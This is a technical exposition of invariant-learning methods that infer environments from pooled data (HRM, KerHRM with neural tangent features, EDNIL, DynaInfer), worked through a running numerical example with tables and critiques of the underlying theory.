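The table shows the HRM objective for every on/off mask in the example, with the two clusters equally weighted, λ = 1 and α = 0.05. Each row uses the best weights for its mask.

| Features in use | Weights | Mean squared error | Penalty | Feature cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| S | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
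| V | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 5.05 |
| S and V | 1.22 and 0 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 2.66 |

Using S alone gives the lowest total. The first row also has no penalty, so the average loss, not the penalty, has to distinguish a useful invariant predictor from one that ignores its input. S lowers the squared error by 0.16, and if α were larger than this, the mask would exclude S as well.

Weighting the clusters equally makes the example easy, because V's correlations with the label cancel and V does not help on average. If the clusters are weighted by size, 80% and 20%, the average loss is the pooled loss, and adding V reduces it from 0.84 to 0.57. The penalty must then outweigh this reduction. Ignoring the feature cost, λ must exceed about 0.13 for S alone to give the lower objective.

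Liu and colleagues prove that the maximal invariant predictor minimizes the average loss plus the penalty for any positive λ. Their proof assumes sufficiency, which the running example violates, so the value of λ matters here. The proof also concerns expected losses, not finite samples. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, by Du and Banerjee, gives finite-sample guarantees for a related method that combines IRM with a limit on the number of features. The amount of data this method needs grows polynomially with the number of invariant features but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

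A soft mask also leaves a loophole, because the predictor can shrink the variance of the gradient for V without relying on V any less. A mask value of 0.1 with a weight of 5.3 on V gives the same prediction as a fully open gate with a weight of 0.53, but the gradient variance is only a hundredth as large. The random noise limits this effect, since a large weight behind a partly open gate makes the prediction fluctuate. With μ = 0 and τ = 0.5, the gate's average opening is about 0.2, and V can lower the pooled squared error by at most 0.09, compared with 0.27 behind a fully open gate.

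### The conversion step

The clustering step needs the variant features, but an invariant predictor is trained to discard them. In the KerHRM paper, Liu and colleagues warn against clustering on the invariant representation, because the differences between sources gradually disappear from it. The result would be worse in the running example, where clustering on S would lead the next predictor to use V.

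HRM obtains the variant features by reversing the mask:

$$\Phi(X) = M \odot X, \qquad \Psi(X) = (1 - M) \odot X$$

HRM treats every feature the mask rejects as variant. In the cat and dog photographs, the right mask is (1, 0, 0), which keeps the animal and returns the background and the signature to the clustering step. HRM does not check that the rejected features are unstable. A feature of pure noise doesn't improve prediction enough to offset the penalty for keeping it, so it goes back to the clustering step along with V.

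With soft masks, the invariant predictor and the clustering step can both receive the same feature. If S has a mask value of 0.9, the clustering step receives 0.1·S. This scaling has little effect on a linear regression, which can compensate with a slope ten times as large. S is fully removed from the clustering step only if its mask value is exactly 1. Clipping makes this possible, because any gate with μ of 1 or more ends at 1.

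In the notes to the code, Liu explains that HRM discards features with a value below 0.20 in the simulation. When the values of different features are close together, Liu recommends keeping the continuous values at test time.

### The full loop

The complete method takes pooled data (x_i, y_i), a number of clusters K, the two noise widths σ and τ, the strengths λ and α, and a maximum number of rounds T.

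1. Set M = (0, …, 0), so that every feature counts as variant.
2. Compute the variant features v_i = (1 − M) ⊙ x_i for every data point.
3. Fit K regression models and their cluster weights to the pairs (v_i, y_i) with EM.
4. Assign each point at random to one of the K learned environments, using its membership probabilities.
5. Minimize the three-part objective over θ and μ on the learned environments.
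6. Remove the noise from the gates by setting m_i = max{0, min{1, μ_i}}, and apply the threshold if there is one.
7. If M has changed and fewer than T rounds have passed, return to line 2.
8. Return the predictor f_θ(M ⊙ x).

In the first round of the running example, the mask M is (0, 0) and EM clusters on both S and V. Suppose it finds the split by V, which has the higher likelihood. The invariant learning step then opens the gate for S, closes the gate for V and sets the weight on S to 0.4. The mask is now (1, 0).

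In the second round, the clustering step receives only V. EM again finds one cluster with a slope near +1 and one with a slope near −1, so the learned environments are the same as before, apart from a few randomly assigned points. The invariant learning step again returns the mask (1, 0). A third round would change nothing because it would start from the same inputs as the second.

If EM finds the split by S in the first round, the loop converges to the mask (0, 1) instead. With the values of λ and α from the table, the objective there is 0.69, lower than the 0.89 at the correct solution, so picking the solution with the lowest final objective would select the wrong one.

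Liu notes that another method for labeled environments could replace the gradient variance penalty in the loop, although the theoretical results might no longer hold.

### Invariant and variant features need separate columns

The mask can only keep or reject whole columns of the data, so HRM assumes that each column is either invariant or variant. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable in fields such as healthcare, finance and marketing, where the raw variables are informative in themselves.

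We can see what happens otherwise by replacing the columns S and V in the running example with A = S + V and B = S − V. This loses no information, and 0.2·A + 0.2·B equals 0.4·S, the predictor HRM should find. But this predictor needs both columns, so both gates must be open. The gradient for A is −1.68 in one cluster and +1.68 in the other, and the gradient for B has the opposite signs, which brings the penalty to 5.64. With λ = 1 and α = 0.05, the best available choice is to reject both columns and predict nothing. Even if a weaker penalty left both gates open, the conversion step would have no features left to pass on.

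Images mix their features in a similar way. The same pixel can show part of a cow in one photograph and grass in the next, so no fixed set of pixels always contains only the animal. In Colored MNIST, each digit appears in either the red or the green channel. A mask that removes the red channel erases every red digit, and the blank image still reveals that the digit was red. Keeping both channels preserves the shape of every digit but also its color.

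Koyama and Yamaguchi's original algorithm does not require invariant and variant features to be in separate columns, since its penalty applies to all the weights of a network and the extra gradient step replaces the mask. However, it never isolates the variant features, which HRM needs for the next round of clustering. Liu and colleagues therefore restricted HRM to separate columns, so that once the mask has identified the invariant columns, the remaining ones are the variant features.

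## The kernel version for features that cannot be separated in the raw data

HRM's mask can only keep or reject whole columns, so HRM fails when the columns are A = S + V and B = S − V, even though adding them cancels V. KerHRM replaces the mask with a direction, which defines a weighted combination of features. Its invariant learning step looks for a combination whose relation to the label is stable, and its conversion step subtracts that combination from every data point. For A and B, the right direction is (1, 1).

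A weighted sum of pixels cannot separate a cow from the grass around it, so images need better features than the raw input. *Integrated Latent Heterogeneity and Invariance Learning in Kernel Space* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the KerHRM paper, takes these features from a neural network. The method runs both steps of the loop on them, then uses the result to guide the network's training.

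### Neural tangent features

Take a network with output f_w(x) and initial weights w₀. If the weights change only slightly, the output changes by approximately the gradient times the change in the weights:

$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + g(x)\cdot(w - w_0), \qquad g(x) = \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)$$

The vector g(x) contains the neural tangent features of the input x, one for each weight in the network. The approximation is linear in the weights but usually not in x, so a linear method applied to g(x) can still learn a nonlinear relation between the input and the label.

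A single hidden unit is enough to show this. Let the output be a·max(0, b₁S + b₂V), with initial weights a = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.5.

| S | V | Output | Feature for a | Feature for b₁ | Feature for b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit is inactive when S = −1, so all the features are zero there. A larger network has other units that respond to these points.

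If training moves a to 1.1 and b₂ to 0.7, the output for S = V = 1 becomes 1.1 × 1.7 = 1.87. The linear approximation gives 1.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.85. The gap of 0.02 is the product of the two changes, 0.1 and 0.2, so it shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller.

### From millions of features to a few

A network with a million weights turns 5,000 data points into a table of five billion numbers. KerHRM compresses this table with a truncated singular value decomposition, which finds the k perpendicular directions that preserve as much of the table as possible. If the rows of G are the feature vectors g(x_i), the decomposition is

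$$G \approx U D P^{\top}$$

where the k columns of P are the directions, and the diagonal matrix D records how strongly the data vary along each one. Every data point then has k reduced features z(x) = Pᵀg(x), and the approximate network becomes a linear model with k coefficients:

$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + z(x)\cdot\theta, \qquad \theta = P^{\top}(w - w_0)$$

Liu and colleagues use values of k between 10 and 25.

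The decomposition does not use the labels. It keeps the directions in which the features vary most, and these may not include the invariant signal. If the features in the running example are S and 3V, and k is 1, the decomposition keeps a combination with a weight of about 0.09 on S and 0.996 on 3V. The sign of this combination always matches the sign of V, so no later step can recover S. The same could happen in an image dataset if the background occupied most of each picture.

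Theory gives some reason to expect the leading directions to carry structure from the data. Li, Han and Yang (2025), in *Eigen Analysis of Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied networks with random weights whose inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian groups. The tangent kernel is the matrix of inner products between the points' tangent features. In this setting, a few of its eigenvalues can be separated from the rest, and their eigenvectors reflect the groups. But in an image collection, the groups may correspond to backgrounds as easily as to animals.

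### Fitting the invariant direction

The first clustering step uses all k reduced features. The invariant learning step then fits θ with the same gradient variance penalty as HRM, but without a mask:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_e\big[L^e(\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\operatorname{trace}\big(\operatorname{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta L^e(\theta))\big)$$

Without a mask, this penalty inflates the weight on S in the running example. This matters much less for KerHRM because it uses only the direction of θ, not its length.

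Columns A and B show how the direction depends on λ. Suppose the clustering step has split the data by whether V agrees with Y, and the clusters are weighted by size, 80% and 20%. The table shows the fitted weights converted back into weights on S and V. Its last column shows what remains of each point, up to a constant factor, after KerHRM removes the fitted direction.

| λ | Weight on S | Weight on V | Angle from S | Remainder |
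|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 63° | −0.89·S + 0.45·V |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 45° | −0.70·S + 0.71·V |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 7° | −0.12·S + 0.99·V |
| 10 | 2.27 | 0.01 | 0.2° | V |

At λ = 10 the weight on S is nearly six times the correct value of 0.4, but the direction is almost exact. At λ = 0 the method reduces to ERM, and the direction is closer to V than to S.

### Removing the direction from each point

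Instead of reversing a mask, KerHRM projects each point onto the space perpendicular to θ:

$$z_V(x) = z(x) - \frac{z(x)\cdot\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

For columns A and B and the exact direction (1, 1), the projection subtracts (A + B)/2 = S from both columns, leaving the pair (V, −V). This pair contains no information about S beyond what V provides. KerHRM therefore solves the case where HRM had to reject both columns.

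Liu and colleagues support this step with a theorem that the remaining features are orthogonal to the invariant direction. It follows directly from the definition of the projection:

$$z_V(x)\cdot\theta = z(x)\cdot\theta - \frac{z(x)\cdot\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = 0$$

The calculation works for any nonzero θ, including one that points toward V, so the theorem does not show that the invariant learning step has found the right direction. Every row of the table above satisfies the theorem. But in the first row, the remainder is −0.89·S + 0.45·V, which always has the opposite sign to S. The next clustering step could then split the data by S, and the invariant learning step would keep V. In this example, S determines the remainder's sign whenever λ is below about 0.1.

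### The linear example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the projection with data of the form

$$X = Y\,(S + \beta_e V) + \text{noise}$$

Here S and V are two fixed, perpendicular directions in the input space instead of two columns. The label shifts each point along S by the same amount in every environment, and along V by an amount β_e that depends on the environment and can be negative. Each raw input column may mix both effects.

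Suppose S and V have length one. If the invariant learning step finds S, the projection gives

$$X - (X\cdot S)\,S = \beta_e\, Y\, V + \text{remaining noise}$$

Only the unstable relation is left. For numbers, let the label be ±1, the noise variance 1 in every direction, and β_e equal to 2 in one environment and −1 in another. The position of a point along S is Y plus noise, so a regression of the label on this position has a slope of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 in both environments. The position along V is β_e·Y plus noise, and the slope is

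$$\frac{\beta_e}{\beta_e^2 + 1}$$

which is 0.4 in the first environment and −0.5 in the second. These are the differences that the clustering step looks for. If β_e were 2 and 3, the slopes would be 0.4 and 0.3. The relation would then differ only in strength, and the two environments would be much harder to tell apart.

If the method finds the wrong direction, V, the projection removes V and leaves Y·S plus noise. The clustering step then has no environmental differences left to find, although the orthogonality theorem still holds.

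The assumption that S and V are perpendicular is necessary for a clean result. A predictor's output is X·θ, and this is unaffected by β_e only if θ is perpendicular to V. When S and V are perpendicular, θ = S meets this condition. Now suppose the angle between them is 60°, so that S·V = 0.5. The invariant predictor must still be perpendicular to V, so it can no longer point along S. After the projection, the position of a point along V is

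$$X\cdot V = (\beta_e + 0.5)\,Y + \text{noise}$$

The additional 0.5 comes from S. In the example, the strengths of 2 and −1 become 2.5 and −0.5. The environments still differ, but the clustering step now receives part of the invariant signal, although it was supposed to receive none.

### Invariant signals spread over several directions

Each round removes a single direction. If several features are invariant, the predictor combines them into one weighted sum, and removing that sum doesn't remove the features.

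Suppose two invariant features, S₁ and S₂, agree with the label 90% and 70% of the time, with independent errors. The least-squares weights are about 0.75 and 0.16. The projection leaves the combination perpendicular to this weight vector, −0.21·S₁ + 0.98·S₂. Its correlation with the label is 0.24, more than half the 0.4 for S₂ alone.

A remainder can affect the clusters even if it has no correlation with the label. If both features agree with the label 70% of the time, their weights are equal and the remainder is S₁ − S₂. This difference is zero except in the 42% of points where the features differ. Among those points, one regression model can predict the label perfectly from this difference when S₁ is right, and a second model with the opposite slope can do so when S₂ is right. If the clustering step uses this split and divides the other points evenly at random, S₁ agrees with the label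 91% of the time in one learned environment and 49% in the other. S₂ shows the reverse pattern. Both features would then appear unstable in the invariant learning step, although they are stable in the true environments.

This doesn't have to happen. If the remainder also contains the variant feature V from the running example, splitting by V predicts every label correctly and has a higher likelihood than splitting by S₁ − S₂. The leftover signal becomes a problem when the variant features explain the labels less well. In a space of 10 to 25 tangent features, there is no reason to expect all the invariant information to lie along one line.

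### Clustering on what remains

The next clustering step fits the same mixture of regressions as HRM, but each cluster's model is linear in z_V(x). Liu and colleagues call this kernel regression because a linear model on the tangent features is a kernel method on the original inputs.

Liu and colleagues describe the clustering objective as convex, which would mean that every local optimum is as good as the best solution. They cite *Convex Clustering with Exemplar-Based Models*, in which Lashkari and Golland prove convexity for a different problem. Lashkari and Golland place a fixed candidate cluster center on every data point and optimize only the candidates' weights, most of which end up at zero. For this problem, EM reaches the best solution from any start in which all the weights are positive. Lashkari and Golland attribute the lack of convexity in ordinary mixture models to the components'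 free parameters, such as movable centers.

KerHRM's centers are regression models learned from the data, so the parameters are free again. The running example shows that the objective is not convex. With V as the only input, slopes of +1 and −1 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 predict every label exactly. Swapping the two clusters gives slopes of −1 and +1 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which is equally good. A convex objective could not be worse halfway between these solutions. But at the halfway point the weights are equal and both slopes are zero, so both models predict zero for every data point. At σ = 0.5, ignoring a shared constant, the average negative log-likelihood is about 0.5 at the two solutions and 2.0 at the halfway point.

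The difference affects which guarantees apply. In one of Lashkari and Golland's experiments, 3,000 points came from 5 to 30 clusters in 20 dimensions. Ordinary EM became less accurate as the number of clusters grew, even with the best of 1,000 random starts, while the convex method remained fairly stable. KerHRM does not have this advantage, and its clusters can depend on the starting point, as they do in HRM.

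A convex version would need a fixed list of candidate regression models. Data points cannot serve as candidates, because infinitely many regression models pass through any single point. A grid with five possible values for each coefficient would contain nearly ten million models at k = 10. KerHRM resembles Lashkari and Golland's paper in its formula, adapted from theirs, which balances the mutual information between points and clusters against the average error.

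### Steering the network

The rounds of clustering and invariant learning produce a direction θ in the k-dimensional space, but the final predictor is the full network. Liu and colleagues train it with a method they call invariant gradient descent. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards the network for moving away from its initial weights in the invariant direction:

$$\min_w\; L(w) + \alpha\Big[1 - \cos\big(\theta,\; P^{\top}(w - w_0)\big)\Big]$$

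The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The coefficient α sets the term's strength and is unrelated to the feature penalty in HRM.

Because the cosine ignores length, the ordinary loss determines how far the network moves. This corrects the inflated weights in the running example. At λ = 10 the invariant learning step gives S a weight of 2.27, but once the direction is fixed, minimizing the pooled loss brings the weight back to 0.4.

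The cosine term encourages the network to follow the target direction but does not force it to. Using V lowers the pooled loss, and a small turn toward V hardly changes the cosine term, so any finite α leaves some weight on V. In the running example, if S is the target direction, the best linear predictor is about 20° away from S at α = 1 and about 2° away at α = 10.

The complete method has the following steps.

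1. Initialize the network and compute the tangent features g(x_i) of every data point.
2. Reduce them to k features z(x_i) with a truncated singular value decomposition.
3. Fit K regression models with EM, using all k features in the first round and the projected features afterwards, and assign the points to learned environments.
4. Fit the direction θ to the reduced features with the gradient variance penalty.
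5. Remove the component along θ from each point.
6. Repeat lines 3 to 5 for a chosen number of rounds.
7. Train the full network with the cosine term.

The loop does not involve the network until the last line. If the tangent features at initialization describe the network badly, the loop can find the right direction for the linear model and still guide the network poorly.

### When a network stays close to linear

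The conditions for the approximation come from the theory of wide networks. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) compares a network's output during training with its linear approximation. For squared loss and a sufficiently small learning rate, the paper proves that the gap is at most of order 1/√n throughout training, where n is the width of the hidden layers. The proof also requires the tangent kernel to have no zero eigenvalues in the infinite-width limit.

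A hidden layer with n units shows where the square root comes from. If the network divides the sum of its units by √n, changing each weight by about 1/√n is enough to change the output by a fixed amount. The linear approximation's error comes from products of two such changes, and each product is about 1/n. Adding these products over n units and dividing by √n gives an error of about 1/√n.

In experiments, the approximation also worked for networks of finite size. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network, a common type of image model, with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of small photographs. Its training curves closely matched those of its linear version. They found that the gradients of the actual network predicted its training better than the theoretical kernel of an infinitely wide network, which supports KerHRM's use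 of gradients from a particular network. However, the error grew with dataset size, so larger datasets need wider networks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the two models could differ much more late in training.

Width is not the only way to reach this regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term lazy training for the situation in which a model behaves like its linear approximation until training stops. They show that almost any model does so if its initial output is close to zero and its output is multiplied by a large enough constant. For squared loss, a sufficient condition is

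$$\lVert f_{w_0} - y\rVert\;\frac{\lVert D^2 f_{w_0}\rVert}{\lVert D f_{w_0}\rVert^2} \ll 1$$

where Df is the gradient with respect to the weights and D²f describes how fast this gradient changes. The condition says that the network can correct its initial error before its gradients change much. Multiplying the output by 100 multiplies both Df and D²f by 100, so the ratio falls by a factor of 100.

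Lazy training makes the direction from KerHRM reliable, but it can also make the network perform much worse. Chizat and colleagues compared widened image networks on CIFAR-10 under ordinary and lazy training.

| Model | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

Earlier methods using linear models on fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2%, so a lack of learned features does not explain the whole gap. Chizat and colleagues trace part of it to poor conditioning, meaning the model learns some directions far more slowly than others. They also mention a specially designed linearized network that avoids this problem and reached 77.4%. They conclude that networks that perform well are far from the lazy regime.

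KerHRM does not use the linear model as its final predictor, so these accuracies do not carry over directly. They are still relevant to its last step, because if the full network performs better than its linear version because its features change, the direction that KerHRM computed from the initial features describes the trained network less accurately.

### Networks that learn features

*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that very wide networks don't have to train lazily, since other ways of scaling the weights let their features change even at infinite width, and that linearized networks are significantly less powerful than fully trained ones. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that in this feature-learning regime, the tangent kernel moves toward the target function. When the initial kernel suits the task poorly, this change can reduce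 the number of examples the network needs.

This change could affect how many directions KerHRM needs. According to *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026), the effective dimension of the tangent features can fall between initialization and the end of training, so a decomposition with k = 10 might preserve more of the useful signal in a trained network than in a new one. But if the gradients were taken after ERM training on the running example, the network would already rely on V, and the kernel would have moved toward V too. Gradients at initialization are less useful for the task, though the misleading labels have not yet influenced them.

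*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) warns more generally against carrying methods over from the kernel regime to networks that learn features. Its example is the common practice of penalizing large weights or large movements from the initial weights, which has a clear justification for linearized networks that no longer applies once features change. The cosine term in KerHRM has a similar problem, because moving the weights in a given direction always has the same effect on a linear model's predictions but can have a different effect on a network's predictions as its gradients change during training.

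Researchers disagree over how sharply to separate the two regimes. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that even lazy networks have meaningful features that evolve during training, if one defines features as something other than the activations of individual units. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) discusses a matrix model in which some singular values follow the lazy pattern and others the feature-learning pattern, and suggests distinguishing the regimes separately for each direction. For KerHRM, this would mean that the approximation could hold along some of the k directions and fail along others. A network's overall distance from its linear version would then be a poor test, because the approximation has to hold along the invariant direction in particular.

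## Extensions to neural networks, graphs, time series and other data

HRM's loop works only if the clustering step can still use the variant features after the invariant learning step has excluded them. HRM recovers them by reversing its mask, and KerHRM by a projection in a fixed feature space. Neither option is available in a deep network trained end to end, because the network learns its own features and stops computing V when training penalizes V. In the running example, a network that has converged to 0.4·S passes only S to the clustering step. Liu and colleagues left combining the loop with deep learning to future work.

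Later methods keep the variant information available in different ways. EDNIL trains a separate network for it. DynaInfer, a method for physical systems, makes it a permanent part of the final model. UAED requires the user to specify which aspects of the data may vary. The problem does not arise in EIIL, because it infers the environments only once, from a fixed reference model.

### A separate network for the variant features

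Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, proposed EDNIL, which trains two models side by side. An invariant predictor Φ makes the final predictions. An environment inference network, used only during training, sorts the training points into environments. Since the two models have separate weights, Φ can drop V without removing it from the inference network.

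The environment inference network has an encoder Ψ and several output layers, called heads. All heads receive the same encoded features, but each has its own weights, so it can learn a different relation between the features and the label. Each head corresponds to the regression model at the center of an HRM cluster.

A data point belongs to the environment whose head predicts its label best. With ℓ as the loss and t as a constant called the temperature, the probabilities are

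$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp\big(-\ell(f_e(\Psi(x)), y)/t\big)}{\sum_{e'} \exp\big(-\ell(f_{e'}(\Psi(x)), y)/t\big)}$$

For squared error and t = 2σ², these probabilities equal HRM's membership probabilities with equal cluster weights. With t = 0.5 and the slopes from the first EM update of the running example, EDNIL would also give a probability of 0.982 to a point where V agrees with Y.

### The diversification loss

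HRM fits its clusters by maximum likelihood. EDNIL instead trains the encoder and the heads on the sum of three losses. The environment diversification loss makes the assignments more definite:

$$L_{ED} = -\sum_i w_i \max_e \log P(e \mid x_i, y_i)$$

The weight w_i is larger for points in small environments, up to a cap, so that a rare relation is not lost among the common ones.

This loss depends only on how much the heads' errors differ. Suppose V is the only input, and two heads have slopes of +b and −b. Their squared errors differ by 4b on every point, so the loss per point, before weighting, is ln(1 + e^(−4b/t)). At t = 0.5 it is 0.69 when b = 0, 0.018 when b = 0.5 and 0.0003 when b = 1. The loss keeps falling beyond b = 1, although the heads then overshoot the labels, which HRM's likelihood would penalize.

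As a result, EDNIL splits the data in some cases where HRM does not. In the example, HRM's best solution at σ = 1 was two identical clusters. At the corresponding temperature, t = 2, EDNIL's diversification loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.13 when the slopes move from zero to +1 and −1. Like HRM with a small σ, EDNIL can split data from a single source into different environments.

When the encoder passes on both S and V, splitting by V and splitting by S give the same diversification loss, because that loss omits the cluster weights that made HRM's likelihood favor V.

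The starting point determines whether the data are first divided by S or by V. Before the main training, Huang and colleagues train the encoder and one arbitrary head with ERM. In the running example, this head starts at about 0.27·S + 0.53·V. If the other head starts near zero, its squared error is about 1 everywhere. The ERM head's error is at most 0.54 where V agrees with Y and at least 1.60 where V disagrees, so the first assignment divides the data by V. If S were right 85% of the time instead of 70%, the same pretraining would lead to a division by S.

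This resembles EIIL's dependence on its reference model, but Huang and colleagues found EDNIL less sensitive in practice. On Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, they varied the rate at which color disagrees with the label from 10% to 30%. EIIL failed as color became less predictive, while EDNIL stayed closer to IRM with ideal environment labels. At 30%, shape predicts the label better than color, so the calculation above implies that EDNIL could perform poorly. One possible explanation for its better result is that a network learns color before shape, so the ERM head relies on color even when shape is the better predictor.

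### Excluding splits by label and by invariant features

Like HRM's clusters, the heads can also split the data by the label itself. The label independence loss counters this by reducing the mutual information between the environment and the label:

$$L_{LI} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\Big[\sum_y P(y \mid e) \log P(y \mid e)\Big]$$

In the running example, it is −0.69 for the split by V, where each environment has equal numbers of positive and negative labels, and zero for the split by label. Huang and colleagues first divide continuous labels into quartiles.

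Without this term, EDNIL split the data by label on a version of the Adult income dataset, and its accuracy under the largest shift fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the same as ERM's. But the term also discourages splits along real sources that have different label frequencies, such as two hospitals with different rates of a disease. This is a problem only if no label-balanced split exposes the same variant features.

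The invariance preserving loss carries the feedback from the predictor to the environments. It measures how much the average loss of the predictor Φ varies between environments:

$$L_{IP} = \operatorname{Var}_{e}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\Phi(X), Y) \mid e]\big)$$

Φ stays fixed in this step, and only the environments change. If Φ has learned the relation between S and the label, the loss discourages splits that change this relation, because they make Φ do better in one environment than in another.

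The table gives this loss for three predictors in the running example, with the environments weighted by size.

| Current predictor Φ | Split by V | Split by S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4·S | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.6·V | 0.92 | 0 |
| ERM, 0.27·S + 0.53·V | 0.58 | 0.11 |

The loss preserves the right split when the predictor is right, but if the predictor is based on V, the loss preserves the split by S, which will lead the next predictor to use V again. HRM can make the same self-reinforcing error.

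The last row matters early in training. Huang and colleagues apply the full invariance penalty to Φ only after 20% to 80% of the training steps, so Φ is close to an ERM predictor at the start. During this period, the feedback works against the split by V. A large coefficient on the invariance preserving loss could push the environments toward S before Φ drops V.

On the Adult data, the feedback helped overall. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, accuracy under the largest shift fell from 77.5% to 72.5%, and its standard deviation across runs rose from 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

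### How the two models take turns

EDNIL trains Φ with the IRM penalty instead of the gradient variance penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\; \sum_e w_e \Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The IRM penalty accounts only for changes in the scale of the output, so it is zero at 0.4·S without the mask that HRM needs. This makes it easier to use with an ordinary deep network, but it has IRM's known weaknesses.

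The weight w_e is proportional to the average confidence of the assignments in environment e, so environments that the network has not yet separated well get less weight. An environment's size does not affect its weight. In the running example, the two clusters contain 80% and 20% of the data, but EDNIL weights them nearly equally once the heads have separated, which makes V easier to reject.

With β and γ as the strengths of the last two inference losses, the complete method runs as follows.

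1. Train the encoder and one head with ERM.
2. Compute the probabilities P(e | x, y) and assign each point to its most likely environment.
3. Update the encoder and the heads on L_ED + β·L_LI + γ·L_IP, with Φ fixed.
4. Update Φ on its weighted loss and penalty, with the environments fixed.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until training ends, and keep only Φ.

EDNIL therefore alternates in small updates, whereas HRM fits a complete set of clusters before it trains a predictor. EDNIL's inference network also receives only the predictor's losses, not the rejected columns that HRM passes to its clustering step, so it has to find the variant features itself.

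Huang and colleagues usually use two to five heads. When they tested five on Colored MNIST, where two environments are enough, the extra heads settled at a moderate, nearly constant loss and had little effect on the assignments.

They choose the hyperparameters by holding out 10% of the training data, dividing it into environments with the trained inference network, and taking the setting that scores best in its worst environment. This uses no test data, but a wrong split can make a wrong predictor look good. In the running example, this rule would favor a setting that splits the data by S, because the resulting predictor uses V and scores 80% in both environments, compared with 70% for the correct predictor under the correct split.

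### What EDNIL's theory covers

Huang and colleagues connect their method to two conditions that the ZIN paper set for useful environments. S should be invariant across them, and knowing the environment should help to predict the label from V:

$$H(Y \mid S) = H(Y \mid S, E), \qquad H(Y \mid V) > H(Y \mid V, E)$$

In the running example, the split by V satisfies both conditions and the split by S fails both.

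To derive the conditions, Huang and colleagues assume a causal graph in which S causes the label Y, and both Y and the environment cause V. The label is then independent of the environment given S, but conditioning on V makes them dependent because both cause V. For example, when V = +1, the label is +1 with probability 0.96 in source A and 0.32 in source B.

The label independence loss reflects the graph's assumption that the environment does not affect Y, while the diversification and invariance preserving losses correspond to the conditions on V and S. The proof shows that environments generated by this graph can satisfy the conditions, but not that minimizing the three losses will produce such environments. The split by S violates the graph but has the same diversification and label independence losses as the split by V, so only the invariance preserving loss can exclude it, and only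 if Φ already relies mainly on S.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not follow the assumed graph and that the method needs a stronger guarantee.

### Results on text

The encoder can be any network that suits the data. Huang and colleagues used ResNet-34, a standard image network, for photographs and DistilBERT, a small language model, for text. They did not test graphs, but the encoder could in principle be a network designed for them.

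Their text experiment used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some patterns in the second sentence correlate strongly with one answer, so a model can often predict the correct answer without the first.

Huang and colleagues measured this shortcut by training a model on the second sentence alone. Its predictions were correct with high confidence on 67% of the examples, wrong with high confidence on 16%, and low in confidence on the rest. The table shows how the methods performed on examples where the shortcut helps and on those where it misleads.

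| Method | Accuracy, shortcut helps | Accuracy, shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.7% | 52.6% |
| EIIL | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| EDNIL | 94.2% | 54.5% |
| IRM with ideal environments | 92.3% | 56.9% |

EDNIL gained 1.9 points over ERM on the difficult examples. The standard deviations are about one point, so the improvement is modest. IRM gained 4.3 points with environments that Huang and colleagues built from the known shortcut. This suggests that better environments could increase the gain but that much of the difficulty would remain.

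Huang and colleagues left KerHRM out of this comparison because they considered it too computationally demanding for large pretrained models. On Colored MNIST, they trained it on 5,000 of the 50,000 images. An EDNIL run on 100,000 SNLI examples took about an hour on one consumer graphics card and used 10 gigabytes of its memory.

### Dynamical systems

The state of a dynamical system changes over time according to fixed equations. The equations for a predator and its prey, for instance, may have the same form in every habitat but different growth and hunting rates. If a dataset combines observations from several habitats without habitat labels, a single model learns an average that fits none of them well.

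Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, introduced DynaInfer for this problem. Shixuan Liu, the first author, is not the Jiashuo Liu who led the work on HRM, although Peng Cui is an author of both. DynaInfer divides the model into shared parameters θ and parameters φ_e for each environment. It chooses these parameters and the environment e_i of each trajectory i to minimize

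$$\sum_i \int \Big\lVert \frac{dx^i_t}{dt} - h(x^i_t;\, \theta, \phi_{e_i}) \Big\rVert^2 dt \;+\; \lambda \sum_e \Omega(\phi_e)$$

Here x is the state of the system and h is the model's prediction of how fast x changes. The penalty Ω keeps the environment-specific parameters small, since otherwise they could account for all of the dynamics and leave nothing for the shared part to learn.

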